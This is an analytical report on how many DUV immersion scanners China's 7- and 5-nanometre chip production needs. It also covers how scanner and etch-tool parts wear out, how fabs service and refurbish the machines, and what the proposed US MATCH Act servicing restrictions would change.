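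Published counts of the exposures in a 7-nanometre process without EUV range from 34 to 54. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* gives up to 34 steps without EUV and nine with it. The 2014 news item *Intel to introduce EUV in 2016* already attributed those numbers to a forecast by the ASML executive Martin van den Brink. In 2016 ASML told investors that a 7-nanometre chip would need 54 immersion exposures without EUV, or 19 immersion and nine EUV exposures with it, according to a summary in the forum thread *Latest update on EUV, immersion and ASML's roadmap for 2020-2025*.

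The two forecasts may be compatible. Subtracting 19 from 54 leaves 35 exposures that nine EUV exposures would replace, almost exactly the 2014 figure of 34. So the 2014 figure probably covers only the finest layers, and 54 covers every immersion exposure.

ASML had a reason to count high, since it was trying to sell EUV machines. A reply in the same thread also objects that its count assumed the worst case, with four cutting exposures on a quadruple-patterned layer when two would probably be enough. But SMIC seems to work close to that worst case. An analysis of teardown images on the chip industry forum SemiWiki infers four exposures for each of the two lowest wiring layers in N+2 and three for each of the next two, 14 in total. For N+3 it infers 14 or 15. The connections between layers need more exposures, sometimes as many as the wires.

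A true 5-nanometre process would need far more exposures. In *CSTIC 2023*, Chen discussed a Shanghai group's paper on making 5-nanometre chips without EUV and estimated that the multipatterned layers alone would need about 80 masks, with up to six on a single layer. ASML expected 19 immersion exposures to remain even with EUV, and adding these brings the total to about 100.

### How many scanners a given output needs

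The number of scanners then follows from one line of arithmetic:

scanners = (wafers a month × 12 × exposures per wafer) ÷ passes per scanner per year

With round figures of 50,000 wafers a month, 40 exposures per wafer and 60 per cent of rated speed, a chipmaker would need about 17 scanners. SMIC does not publish its 7-nanometre output, so the table covers several possible levels, assuming each scanner makes 1.5 million passes a year.

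| Wafers a month | 7 nm, 34 exposures | 7 nm, 54 exposures | 5 nm, 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 7 | 11 | 20 |
| 50,000 | 14 | 22 | 40 |
| 100,000 | 27 | 43 | 80 |

Uncertainty about scanner productivity widens each of these estimates. Making 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres takes 9 scanners with the most favourable inputs (34 exposures per wafer and 2.2 million passes per scanner a year) and 27 with the least favourable (54 exposures and 1.2 million passes). At 5 nanometres, the cautious estimate is 50 scanners.

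The American Enterprise Institute's main estimate was that the 90 or so immersion scanners Chinese companies bought in 2024 could sustain several million 7-nanometre wafers a year. This is reasonably consistent with the numbers above. At 1.5 million exposures each per year, the scanners could do 135 million, enough for 2.5 million wafers at 54 exposures per wafer or 4 million at 34. But this assumes that all 90 scanners make only 7-nanometre wafers, and many went to fabs that make memory or 28-nanometre chips.

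In early 2023, SemiAnalysis made the bolder claim that SMIC could reorganise its more than 100 DUV tools to make well over 100,000 7-nanometre wafers a month. Based on the table, 100,000 wafers a month would have taken up to 43 immersion scanners. All of China had about 80 to 115 at the time, and SMIC may not have had 43. The claim is easier to believe now that the fleet has at least tripled.

### From wafers to working chips

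The largest chip a scanner can print measures 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. About 60 chips of that size fit on a wafer, compared with about 450 the size of the Kirin 9030, at roughly 140 square millimetres. The yield, or share of chips that work, is much less certain. Industry insiders quoted by the Hindustan Times put it at about 40 per cent for advanced chips made with older lithography tools, compared with the usual 80 per cent. For SMIC's 5-nanometre process, the American Enterprise Institute gives a yield as low as 20 per cent and a cost 40 to 50 per cent above TSMC's. Both SMIC figures come from a press report of March 2025, before N+3 chips were on sale.

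Even with poor yields, Huawei needs only a small share of the scanners' capacity. The company's target for 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies (the pieces of silicon that go into its AI processors), according to the American Enterprise Institute. If every die is the largest possible size and 40 per cent of them work, each wafer gives 24 good dies, and the target takes about 67,000 wafers a year, or 5,600 a month. At 54 exposures per wafer, that would take two or three scanners. At a 20 per cent yield, it would take five, or nine if each wafer also needed 100 exposures.

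Phone processors add little to the demand for scanners. Making ten million chips the size of the Kirin 9030, at a 40 per cent yield, would fully occupy about two more scanners.

A single yield figure can mislead, because large chips fail more often than small ones. In the simplest model, defects fall at random across the wafer and any defect ruins the chip it lands on:

yield = e^(−A × D)

Here A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. SemiAnalysis has put D for SMIC's 7-nanometre process near 0.14, about double the figure for TSMC's N5 and N6, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. At that density, 82 per cent of phone chips would work, but only 30 per cent of the largest chips would. The insiders' figure of 40 per cent would fit a large AI chip of about 650 square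 millimetres.

N+3 is newer and probably has a higher defect density. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded in March that SMIC could make production-quality phone chips on N+3, but that low yields would rule out using N+3 for the much larger chips in data centres. Both can be true under the model. At a purely illustrative defect density of 0.5, half of all phone chips would work, but only about 1 per cent of the largest chips would.

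Designers can reduce the yield problem of large dies by making smaller ones and joining them with advanced packaging. If a designer split the largest chip into four, each piece would have a yield of about 34 per cent at the same defect density, and the packaging plant could test the pieces and discard the bad ones before joining them. According to TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026), this approach might give Chinese designers reasonable yields and large volumes, especially if foundries such as SMIC doubled their wafer capacity.

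### Which scanners are precise enough

The calculation so far treats all immersion scanners as equal, but they differ in overlay. An NXT:1980Di keeps overlay within 1.6 nanometres if a wafer returns to the same machine and the same wafer table for each layer, and within 2.5 nanometres if it moves between matched machines. Raaijmakers (2021) gives 1.4 nanometres for the NXT:2000i and 1 nanometre for the NXT:2050i. ASML markets the NXT:1980Fi for "mid-critical" layers, just above the most sensitive ones.

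The older type is still good enough for 7 nanometres. ASML's engineers presented the NXT:1980Di in 2016 as a machine for 7- and 5-nanometre production, and according to SemiWiki's analysis, TSMC's N7 and the comparable Intel 7 went into mass production on scanners of the NXT:1970 and NXT:1980 types. But to align layers to within 1.6 nanometres rather than 2.5, a fab using these scanners has to send each wafer back to the same machine, so wafers queue for that machine while others stand free. This is one reason to take the cautious figure of 1.2 million passes seriously.

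SMIC can also reserve its better scanners for the hardest layers. It has at least five NXT:2000i and four NXT:2050i, according to SemiWiki's analysis. At 1.5 million passes a year each, those nine machines could do all of the roughly 35 finest exposures on about 32,000 7-nanometre wafers a month. If they did only the 15 exposures for the four lowest wiring layers, they could handle 75,000 wafers a month. SemiWiki also considers them more than sufficient for the demanding layers of N+3, even allowing for maintenance downtime.

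Fabs may also be able to improve their older machines. Any NXT system can be upgraded to the latest technology, according to ASML's *DUV lithography systems*. The US rules of December 2024 restrict software that would adapt scanners for multipatterning, but the American Enterprise Institute cites reports that Chinese engineers have continued to develop their own tools for making 7-nanometre chips on older ASML machines.

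### What a surplus of scanners is worth

If advanced logic needs about a tenth of the fleet or less, a Chinese government that put 7-nanometre production first would have a large reserve of scanners. It could reassign scanners from other work as the ones in advanced fabs wore out, or strip some for parts. The reserve is much smaller for the newest models, since China has only 28 of them.

The arithmetic suggests that China could expand 7-nanometre production by reassigning scanners, at the expense of other chips. The AI Futures Project argues that until China can build good enough immersion scanners itself, it can expand this production only by importing more, which would be right if every scanner kept its present use. SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong at the government's direction, according to Ahmad and Wagner, so Hua Hong could in principle switch its own 28-nanometre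 scanners to 7-nanometre wafers without moving them. For machines under US rules, that change of end use could need a licence.

Reassigning memory makers' scanners to logic would greatly reduce memory output, because memory production uses a lot of scanner time. Tom's Hardware expects CXMT to reach about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. At that volume, each immersion exposure in its process occupies about three scanners. If the process had 20 such exposures, an illustrative number, it would need 56 scanners, more than twice as many as 50,000 wafers a month of 7-nanometre logic would need. CXMT's plans would take it past 600,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*.

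Memory is also very profitable currently. CXMT's gross margin was about 85 per cent in the first half of 2026, after contract prices for DRAM nearly doubled in one quarter. Taking scanners from CXMT would sacrifice some of the most lucrative chips made in China, and taking them from 28-nanometre lines would reduce supplies to carmakers and electronics firms. A government might accept these losses in a crisis, but companies are unlikely to move the scanners on their own.

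### What may run short first

Ninety scanners working only on 7-nanometre wafers could produce about 60 million of the largest dies a year at a 40 per cent yield. Huawei is aiming for 1.6 million. Fabs also use their scanners for other chips, which explains part of the gap, but its size suggests that something else is scarcer than scanners.

Etch and deposition are strong candidates for the main limit on output, because multipatterning adds so much of both. The quality of that work matters as much as the number of tools. SemiWiki's analysis argues that the hardest part of quadruple patterning is controlling the thickness of the deposited film and the width of the etched lines, and blames this, more than the scanners, for N+3's poor yields. It notes that Intel reached a distance of 54 nanometres between transistor gates with the same type of scanner, while SMIC has only reached 57. This evidence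 is indirect, since nobody outside SMIC has its defect records. However, Ahmad and Wagner found physical signs of difficulty with these steps in the Kirin 9030, where the trenches for the finest wires narrow towards the bottom much more than those in the layers above.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked DRAM that sits beside an AI processor, may limit production even sooner. The United States banned its export to China in December 2024, and no Chinese company yet makes it in volume. CXMT plans limited production of one recent type, HBM3E, by the end of 2026, with yields of about 20 to 30 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent at South Korea's SK Hynix. Huawei sells a card with 112 gigabytes of HBM but does not say who makes the memory. Some chips for running trained AI models can use ordinary DRAM instead, but training processors still need HBM.

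A ban on new scanner sales would take a long time to reduce China's output of AI chips, because the numbers do not support the view that scanners alone are its most consequential bottleneck. The American Enterprise Institute ranks logic fabrication as the most consequential, above memory and packaging, which may be right for logic tools as a whole.

### How much further the process can shrink

David Dai, an analyst at Bernstein, told the Hindustan Times that China's chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have. Ahmad and Wagner agree that several layers of N+3 are close to the practical limit of DUV multipatterning, but they sketch a possible N+4 with 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about the density of TSMC's 5-nanometre process. SMIC would have to run four wires instead of five between each cell's power lines and reduce the spacing between gates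 from 57 to 54 nanometres. One or two more wiring layers would then need quadruple patterning. N+5 would move the power supply to the back of the wafer and reach about 164 million transistors per square millimetre.

In their view, each change is plausible on its own, but the changes together would make N+4 harder than N+3 was, with higher costs and less margin for error. SemiWiki's analysis puts a DUV version of N+4 in 2027 or 2028, with products a year later. Dai's statement is probably too strong about what is physically possible, but it may still be right about what is profitable, particularly for large AI chips, since SMIC has yet to show good yields on N+3.

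A SMIC patent application gives some support to the view that the company is no longer pursuing the tightest dimensions. The application covers a layer that takes up to five masks, and Chen concludes in *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach* that its aim is more flexible designs with looser spacing, not higher density.

Huawei has proposed stacking dies as an alternative to shrinking transistors. Its LogicFolding technique splits a block of logic across two or more dies and bonds them face to face, and its roadmap reaches 215 million transistors per square millimetre of package by 2030. Each layer is a separately patterned piece of silicon, so a two-layer chip takes about twice the wafer area and twice the scanner time of a flat chip with the same footprint, before any losses in bonding.

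## What wears out, and what keeps a machine running?

A scanner has tens of thousands of parts, and they wear out at different rates. In a busy fab, the laser needs new parts about once a year, while the lens may last as long as the machine. An etch tool uses up some of its parts in weeks. A fab that lost its suppliers would run short of some parts long before others, and the shortages would often spoil the finest chip layers before they stopped any machine.

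### The laser

An immersion scanner gets its light from an excimer laser, which produces a flash of ultraviolet each time it sends an electrical discharge through a mixture of argon, fluorine and other gases. Most models fire up to 6,000 times a second. Two companies make these lasers for advanced fabs: Cymer, a San Diego firm that ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan.

Each discharge erodes the electrodes a little, and the light gradually damages the laser's optics, so makers measure wear in pulses. Cymer (2017) gave the service interval of its earlier immersion lasers as 30 billion pulses, or seven to eight months in a busy fab. The company had redesigned the chamber, the vessel that holds the gas and electrodes, to extend the interval to 40 billion. Cymer (2018) reported that customers had installed more than 400 of these upgrades within a year and that most of the upgraded lasers were exceeding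 the new target.

The older interval shows how hard a busy fab works its lasers:

30 billion pulses ÷ 6,000 pulses a second = 5 million seconds, or 58 days

If those 58 days of firing are spread over seven or eight months, the laser fires about a quarter of the time, or about 48 billion pulses a year. The times in this table are based on that rate.

| Scanner part | How it degrades | Published life | Maker |
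|---|---|---|---|
| Laser gas | Fluorine runs down and impurities build up | 2 billion pulses (2 weeks) | Gas suppliers |
| Laser chamber | Electrodes erode | 60–80 billion pulses (15–20 months) | Cymer, Gigaphoton |
| Line-narrowing module | Heat and ultraviolet light damage its optics | 60–110 billion pulses (15–27 months) | Cymer, Gigaphoton |
| Projection lens | Ultraviolet light slowly alters the glass and coatings | No public figure | Zeiss |
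| Water-handling parts | Seals wear and dirt collects | No public figure | ASML |
| Wafer stages | Wafer tables, hoses and motors wear | No public figure | ASML |
| Sensors | Readings drift | No public figure | ASML |
| Control computers | Boards fail and components go out of production | No public figure | ASML and its suppliers |

The gas figure is for Cymer's XLR lasers, which according to Silicon Semiconductor extended the refill interval from 100 million pulses to 2 billion. The chamber and module figures are Gigaphoton's. Its engineers reported in *Next-generation ArF laser technologies for multiple-patterning immersion lithography supporting leading edge processes* that they had raised the chamber's life from 60 billion pulses to 70 billion, and the line-narrowing module's from 60 billion to 110 billion. The company later raised the chamber's life to 80 billion. Gigaphoton's *An Immersion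 Lithography Light Source That Meets More Stringent Technological Demands* advertises a 30 per cent longer maintenance cycle for the modules of one newer laser.

The line-narrowing module restricts the laser to a very narrow band of wavelengths, because the scanner's lens cannot focus different wavelengths at the same point. If the band widens or fluctuates, the printed lines vary in width and yield falls. Cymer halved these fluctuations in the laser it designed for the NXT:2000i, which suggests that they matter most on the finest layers.

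Factories use excimer lasers for cutting and drilling, and the short life of their chambers shows how hard a lithography laser's chamber is to copy. Laser Focus World's *Excimer lasers machine in the UV* puts that life at 1 billion to 3 billion pulses, which a busy scanner would use up in one to three weeks. The optics in these lasers last about 500 million pulses, and less with argon fluoride gas, so a scanner would wear them out in under four days. A Chinese supplier would need a chamber that lasts at least 20 times as long as a factory laser's to match those in lithography lasers.

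However, a fab needs few chambers. About 17 scanners could make 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres, and they would use 10 to 14 chambers a year. If all 343 scanners in the Chinese fleet ran that hard, which is unlikely, they would use 200 to 275 a year.

CNAS, citing one expert, writes that ASML's tools need maintenance from the company about every six months, and the American Enterprise Institute gives the same interval. That is close to Cymer's older figure for the laser. CNAS argues that without this maintenance China's fleet would degrade significantly within a year.

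The chamber figures make this plausible for a busy fab with no spares. The scanners in a large fleet will be at every stage of wear, so if chambers last 15 to 20 months, half of the lasers would need a new chamber within about 8 to 10 months. But a fab can delay the problem by stockpiling chambers or by running each scanner less, since a laser that fires half as often takes about twice as long to wear out its electrodes. Chambers can also keep working past their published lives, which are the points at which makers recommend replacement, though their light becomes less stable.

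### The lens, the stages and the software

The German optics company Zeiss makes the projection lenses in ASML's scanners, and ASML owns a stake in Zeiss's lithography business. The lens is the hardest part of the machine to copy, because engineers must polish, coat and align a tall column of large glass elements to within nanometres. A fab with a badly damaged lens would probably need a replacement from Zeiss or from a scrapped scanner.

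The scanner's lens seems to wear slowly, but laser makers treat it as vulnerable. In abstracts published by SPIE, an optics society, Gigaphoton's engineers warn that raising the energy of each pulse shortens the life of the scanner's optics. Cymer's XLR lasers spread the energy of each pulse over a longer time, which lowers its peak power and puts less stress on the glass. Turning up an ageing laser to get more wafers out of it carries some risk to the lens.

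The water film between the lens and the wafer causes a kind of wear that dry scanners do not have. A fitting around the bottom of the lens feeds in ultrapure water and sucks it out while the wafer moves quickly beneath. A worn seal, a bubble or a trapped particle can leave defects on the wafer. The fitting is probably easier to copy than a lens, because it is small and a machinist can measure a used one, but matching how it handles water at full speed would take much more testing than matching its shape.

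The wafer rides on a stage that floats on magnetic fields, so the stage has no ordinary bearings to wear out. The table on top of the stage does wear. It supports the wafer on many tiny pins, and uneven pins bend the wafer slightly and shift the pattern. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* notes that the stage also affects vibration and thermal drift, which matter more as patterns become denser.

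Sensors, which engineers recalibrate regularly, find the alignment marks on each wafer and measure its height. Software then combines these readings with measurements of finished patterns and adjusts the scanner. YieldStar, an ASML measuring system, supplies data for wafer-by-wafer corrections. ASML (2026) writes that its scanners could not make advanced chips without this control software.

The computers that run a machine's software wear out, and their components go out of production. A Chinese engineer could probably build a replacement circuit board, but making it work with software whose source code only ASML has is harder. TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026) identifies proprietary software and process settings, along with precision components, as what independent repair firms would struggle to replace.

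Tom's Hardware, citing a Financial Times investigation, reports that Chinese fabs also buy some of these parts on secondary markets. They include stages, optical elements, sensors and control units, some of them from machines dismantled outside China. Independent engineers, some of them former lithography specialists, install and calibrate the parts. For some repairs at least, this contradicts CNAS's claim that only ASML can provide the specialised maintenance. But the article does not give the number of machines or how well they worked afterwards, so it is weak evidence that fabs could maintain a whole fleet this way.

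The supply of donor machines could be large. ASML (2025) reports about 1,000 scanners in its NXT:1950 to NXT:1980 families. China has about 270 NXT:1980i scanners, which leaves roughly 700 machines in other countries, including some of the older models. But most of these still work, and ASML also buys old machines for parts.

### Etch tools use up their own parts

The plasma in an etch tool erodes the chamber as well as the wafer. *Predicting Time-to-Failure of Plasma Etching Equipment using Machine Learning* (2019) lists the conditions a fab must keep stable for a reliable etch: pressure, gas temperature and composition, voltage, wafer cooling and plasma composition. Wear in nearly any part disturbs at least one of these conditions.

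| Etch-tool part | What it does | How it degrades |
|---|---|---|
| Edge ring | Surrounds the wafer and keeps the plasma even up to its rim | Plasma eats away its surface |
| Electrostatic chuck | Grips the wafer with electric charge and controls its temperature | Its surface roughens, so grip and cooling become uneven |
| Showerhead | Spreads gas over the wafer | Its holes widen |
| Confinement ring | Keeps the plasma above the wafer | Plasma erodes it, which changes how gas flows out |
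| Radio-frequency generator | Powers the plasma | Electronics age and the delivered power drifts |
| Vacuum pumps | Remove gas and waste | Corrosive waste attacks them and deposits collect |
| Chamber coatings | Protect the walls | They erode and shed particles |

Few figures have been published for how long these parts last, and no single figure would suit every fab, because wear depends on the gases, the power and the material being etched. The best available figure is for an aluminium upper electrode, which served as the showerhead in one older Tokyo Electron chamber. It lasted 500 hours of plasma, and 1,200 after engineers improved it. If the plasma is on half the time, each electrode lasts six to fourteen weeks. A chamber therefore uses four to nine electrodes a year, while a scanner uses less than one laser chamber.

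Edge rings also wear steadily enough for toolmakers to plan for the wear. A patent, *Mid-ring erosion compensation in substrate processing systems*, describes a controller that uses a ring's hours of use and rate of wear to calculate how far it has eroded, then adjusts its height to compensate. This delays replacement until too little of the ring is left to adjust. Another patent, *Confinement ring with extended life*, explains that one reason to replace confinement rings periodically is that erosion changes how easily gas escapes past them, which makes the process drift.

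Rings, showerheads and coatings are much easier to copy than a lens because their shapes are fairly simple. The difficulty is in the material. CoorsTek's *Ceramic Components for Plasma Etch Equipment* stresses high purity, since an impure part can contaminate wafers, and the parts must also survive harsh cleaning. Specialist firms such as CoorsTek already make many of them, so a fab does not depend on the toolmaker alone. A chuck is harder to copy because it combines electrodes, cooling and an insulating ceramic in one part. Radio-frequency generators and pumps are separate units that a workshop can remove and rebuild.

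Fabs also stop etch tools to clean them. One reason, according to Lam Research's lecture *Introduction to Plasma Etching* (2017), is that polymer from the process builds up on chamber parts and changes the etch rate. The effect can appear within a few wafers. *Wafer-Level Etch Spatial Profiling for Process Monitoring from Time-Series with Time-LLM* (2026) reports on wafers etched in batches of ten without cleaning the chamber, with the depth measured at 89 points on each one. The results drifted as the chamber's condition changed during each batch.

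A fab removes most of this build-up with frequent plasma cleans, but it must periodically stop the tool, open the chamber and clean it by hand. Engineers can conveniently replace worn rings and electrodes at the same time. An advanced fab therefore needs small etch parts constantly, while its scanners need expensive parts occasionally. A warehouse could plausibly hold several years' supply of laser chambers for a few dozen scanners. Storing several years of parts for every type of etch chamber would be a much larger job, and the fab would have to predict correctly which parts it would need.

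### Drift comes before failure

A dead power supply or a seized pump stops a machine, so the fault is obvious, and replacing the part can get the machine running again. Drift is harder to deal with because the machine keeps processing wafers while its errors slowly grow. A fab notices the drift only if its measuring tools are accurate, and those tools need calibration too.

Software can correct part of the drift. If a scanner prints every wafer two nanometres too far to the left, the control system can shift the next exposure to the right. It cannot correct errors that change unpredictably from one exposure to the next, such as those caused by vibration in a worn stage, so wear that adds random error limits how far software can compensate.

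As a scanner's overlay error grows, it first exceeds what the finest chips can tolerate. The tightest wires are about 20 nanometres wide on a 7-nanometre chip and about 45 on a typical 28-nanometre chip. If, for illustration, each process can tolerate an overlay error of one-eighth of the line width, the limit is 2.5 nanometres for the 7-nanometre chip and 5.6 for the 28-nanometre chip. A scanner whose error grew from 2 nanometres to 4 could no longer make the tightest layers of the 7-nanometre chip, but it would still be well within the limit for the 28-nanometre chip.

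Multipatterning makes the limit stricter, because several exposures must fit together within one layer. If two exposures each miss the layer beneath by 2.5 nanometres in random directions, the typical error between them is larger:

√(2.5² + 2.5²) = 3.5 nanometres

A 5-nanometre process has narrower lines and perhaps twice as many exposures, so it would go out of tolerance even sooner. The NXT:1980Fi has little margin to begin with. *China DUV Risks For ASML*, from the investor newsletter helioscapitalpartner, gives the machine's overlay between matched machines as 2.5 nanometres when new, the same as for the older NXT:1980Di.

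Etch drift works in a similar way. In quadruple patterning, the width of the etched walls decides where the final lines fall, and a one-nanometre error is 5 per cent of a 20-nanometre line but only about 2 per cent of a 45-nanometre one. According to Semiconductor Digest's *Lam Research takes uniformity control to the edge*, chipmakers can counter this drift by adding hand cleans to bring a chamber back to its standard condition, and they need more of them as tolerances tighten. A poorly supplied 7-nanometre line might therefore first produce fewer wafers, because its tools spend more time open for cleaning, and then see its yield fall.

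War on the Rocks, a defence and security publication, says small deviations in alignment, temperature or contamination can compromise the whole process in EUV machines. DUV scanners are more forgiving, but SMIC runs them close to their limits, which removes much of that advantage.

### Moving old machines to easier layers

A scanner that has drifted too far for the finest layers can still do useful work, even in the same fab. About 19 of a 7-nanometre wafer's 54 immersion exposures are probably less demanding, since ASML did not expect EUV to replace them. A fab making 50,000 wafers a month with 22 scanners could use its eight most worn machines for those exposures and the other 14 for the rest. About a third of its scanners could then drift out of the tightest tolerance without reducing output.

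Splitting the work between old and new machines reduces overlay accuracy somewhat wherever a layer made on one must line up with a layer made on the other, so the fab would have to choose carefully which layers to run on each.

When a scanner is no longer good enough for any 7-nanometre layer, its owner can move it to a 28-nanometre line and replace it with a less worn scanner from that line. Engineers would have to dismantle, transport, reassemble and recalibrate each machine, which requires skilled people even when no new parts are needed. If the two lines share a building, the fab can leave the scanners in place and swap which wafers go to each one.

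Etch chambers can also be moved from cutting the finest lines to removing material where an error of a nanometre matters less. Chipmakers elsewhere already pass machines down this way, and ASML says its systems often outlast the first customer's need for them.

The 28-nanometre lines would absorb the wear, so 7-nanometre production could continue well after the average scanner had become too worn for it.

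### What happens to machines that ASML supports

The PAS 5500, a series of lithography machines that ASML introduced in the early 1990s, shows how long a machine can last with its maker's help. Powers (2023) reported in *Revitalization through refurbishment*, an article for ASML, that about 95 per cent of the series, some 1,800 machines, were still in use. ASML also says that 95 per cent of all the systems it sold in the past 30 years were still active at the end of 2025. The PAS 5500 figure is more impressive because many machines in the wider group are recent and have had little time to wear out.

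ASML attributes this survival to steady refurbishment. It refurbishes about 30 systems in a typical year, most of them PAS models, and has refurbished and resold more than 600 in all. The company buys an old machine back from its owner, replaces the worn parts, makes any necessary upgrades, and reassembles it for a new customer. Some machines instead supply parts for others. ASML does this work at specialist sites in the Netherlands, Taiwan and the United States.

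Spare parts are the greater challenge. ASML works to keep more than 2,000 service parts available for its PAS, XT and NXT machines. It takes some from decommissioned systems, finds substitutes that fit, and redesigns others. When a supplier is about to stop making a component, ASML can often place a last large order. For parts it can no longer guarantee, it sells a lifetime extension package that replaces the whole module. It also repairs used parts, including at a centre in Beijing, and in 2025 it reused 90 per cent of the parts returned by customers and factories.

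About ten years ago ASML also began a special programme to redesign the PAS 5500's critical electronics, because components had become obsolete, suppliers were ending support, and the engineers who understood the machines were retiring. The work included reverse engineering and recovering lost documentation. ASML now guarantees PAS customers a service roadmap until at least 2035, when the oldest machines will be more than 40 years old.

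This record is an upper bound for machines without support, because all of it depended on ASML's spare parts, tools and trained engineers. Most PAS 5500 owners also make chips for cars, consumer electronics and other uses that do not need the finest features, so a machine can count as active after losing accuracy that a 7-nanometre line would need. The PAS 5500 is simpler than an immersion scanner too, with no water film, and most models use longer, gentler wavelengths than the immersion scanner's 193 nanometres.

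No NXT immersion scanner is old enough to provide the same evidence. The first, the NXT:1950i, shipped around 2008, according to helioscapitalpartner. ASML assumes a 20-year life for each system when it estimates its machines' emissions, and warns that the technical and economic case for extending a machine's life is uncertain. CNAS puts the possible life of a serviced DUV scanner at up to 30 years, and the American Enterprise Institute believes that China's fleet could run indefinitely with servicing. The PAS 5500 makes it believable that a scanner can still work after 30 years, but not that it can still print 7-nanometre layers.

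Repair costs matter less to a Chinese fab that cannot buy a replacement scanner. An ordinary chipmaker retires a scanner when repairs cost more than the machine earns, while a fab under export controls might rebuild it several times. Rebuilding could keep some scanners running longer than their makers would recommend, but the fab would still lack parts and knowledge. Even ASML, which designed the PAS 5500 and still had its suppliers, had to reverse-engineer pieces of it. Chinese engineers working on an NXT:1980i without ASML's help would have much less design knowledge and supplier support.

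## Who services the machines now, and what would a servicing ban change?

ASML and Tokyo Electron still maintain their machines in Chinese fabs, including fabs that make 7-nanometre chips. American toolmakers have needed a licence for such work since October 2022 and have stayed away from the advanced fabs. The MATCH Act was introduced in April 2026 to end that difference, and its original version would have led to a near-total ban on allied servicing at advanced Chinese fabs. The version that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach to the annual defence bill reportedly requires US permission instead.

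### One fab, two sets of rules

The American restriction covers people as well as goods. A "US person", which includes American companies and American citizens working abroad, needs a licence to install, repair or maintain equipment at a Chinese fab that makes advanced chips. The Dutch and Japanese governments have no equivalent rule. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis from a newsletter on Chinese technology, notes that both governments let their companies service machines in Chinese fabs even where the rules would now forbid selling the same machine. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' fabs to do preventive maintenance, calibrate tools and replace parts.

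On a 7-nanometre line in China, ASML can therefore service the scanners and Tokyo Electron can service its machines that coat wafers with resist, but Lam Research cannot service its etch chambers and KLA cannot service its inspection tools. SMIC's output since 2022 shows that a fab can work around the loss of American engineers, but it doesn't show that SMIC could run its scanners without ASML, because SMIC has not had to.

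### What ASML may still do

Under the bill, ASML would have to stop providing maintenance, software updates and spare parts in China, according to the IO+ article of October 2026. This implies that ASML provides all three now. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill extremely unwise, and unnecessary given the rules and agreements already in place, according to Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML*. The Dutch government says it prefers to license exports case by case.

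Press reports in August 2024 pointed to a much stricter policy, saying that the Dutch government planned to limit ASML's repair and maintenance work in China. Later accounts suggest that no broad cut-off followed. McGuire told Congress in November 2025 that allied governments had mostly not restricted servicing, and ChinaTalk describes ASML as still working on advanced scanners in 2026. If the Dutch government had ended this work, the American sponsors would have had little left to demand. Most likely, it kept control through licences and went on approving most of the work, though it may have refused particular parts, models or customers.

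Unlike repairs, upgrades make a machine better than it was when the fab bought it. US rules restrict some upgrade software, so a Chinese fab that wants better overlay from an old scanner has more reason to look outside the official channel than one that only needs a worn part replaced.

### Repairs outside the official channel

The Financial Times investigation into second-hand parts and independent engineers described fabs improving older ASML scanners as well as repairing them. ChinaTalk adds that unauthorised parts vendors are common throughout the chip industry. Someone leaks a part's design to an unauthorised company, which can then sell copies to customers whom the authorised suppliers are not allowed to serve.

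Such work does not necessarily break export controls. A Chinese engineer who trained at ASML and now repairs scanners for a fab in Shanghai probably breaks none, so the machine's continued use counts as outlasting the controls. Buying a wafer stage from a scanner dismantled abroad could be permitted if the part goes to a 28-nanometre fab, but circumvention if it goes to SMIC South.

The unofficial servicing trade is weaker evidence than it seems of how Chinese fabs would cope with a ban. Independent engineers have worked on some machines while ASML serviced the rest, and they could buy parts on a second-hand market that no servicing ban had yet strained. If ASML withdrew, fabs across China would need the same engineers and parts at once.

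### What the bill would do

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the MATCH Act in the House on 2 April 2026, and Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican from Nebraska, introduced a companion bill in the Senate on 13 April. The House text changed substantially within weeks. The table compares the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) with the replacement that Baumgartner took to committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

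| | Senate bill, 13 April | House substitute, 20 April |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match US controls | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Allied servicing at advanced Chinese fabs | Licence required, with a policy of refusing it | Licence required |
| Tools barred from all of China | Include all immersion scanners and cryogenic etch tools | Include immersion scanners of the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i class and everything on the strictest US list |
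| Companies singled out | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong, Huawei | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC |
| Expiry | None | Five years after enactment |

Both versions also cover Chinese toolmakers and any other Chinese-owned fab that makes advanced chips, but they exempt fabs in China that foreign companies already own. The House substitute would cover Huawei's network and Hua Hong only where they produce advanced chips. It might not cover Hua Hong's Fab 6, because Reuters' sources described research on a 7-nanometre process there, and research may not count as production.

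The House version gives US agencies 90 days to review which tools and fabs matter most, while American diplomats press the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers to adopt matching controls. After 240 days, the agencies must either certify to Congress that every supplier country has done so or name those that have not. The Commerce Department must then extend US controls to the named countries' exports. It could do this by removing allied countries' current exemptions or by restricting the American components in their machines. The goods Washington may control include foreign goods with any controlled American content and foreign goods containing a chip made with American technology.

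Press accounts disagree because there are two deadlines. Some give allies the 150 days in the bill as introduced, while the Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* gives eight months, the House's 240 days. The disagreement lasted into the autumn. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a newsletter article opposing the bill, describes a Senate amendment to the defence bill that kept the 150 days and the 90-day extension.

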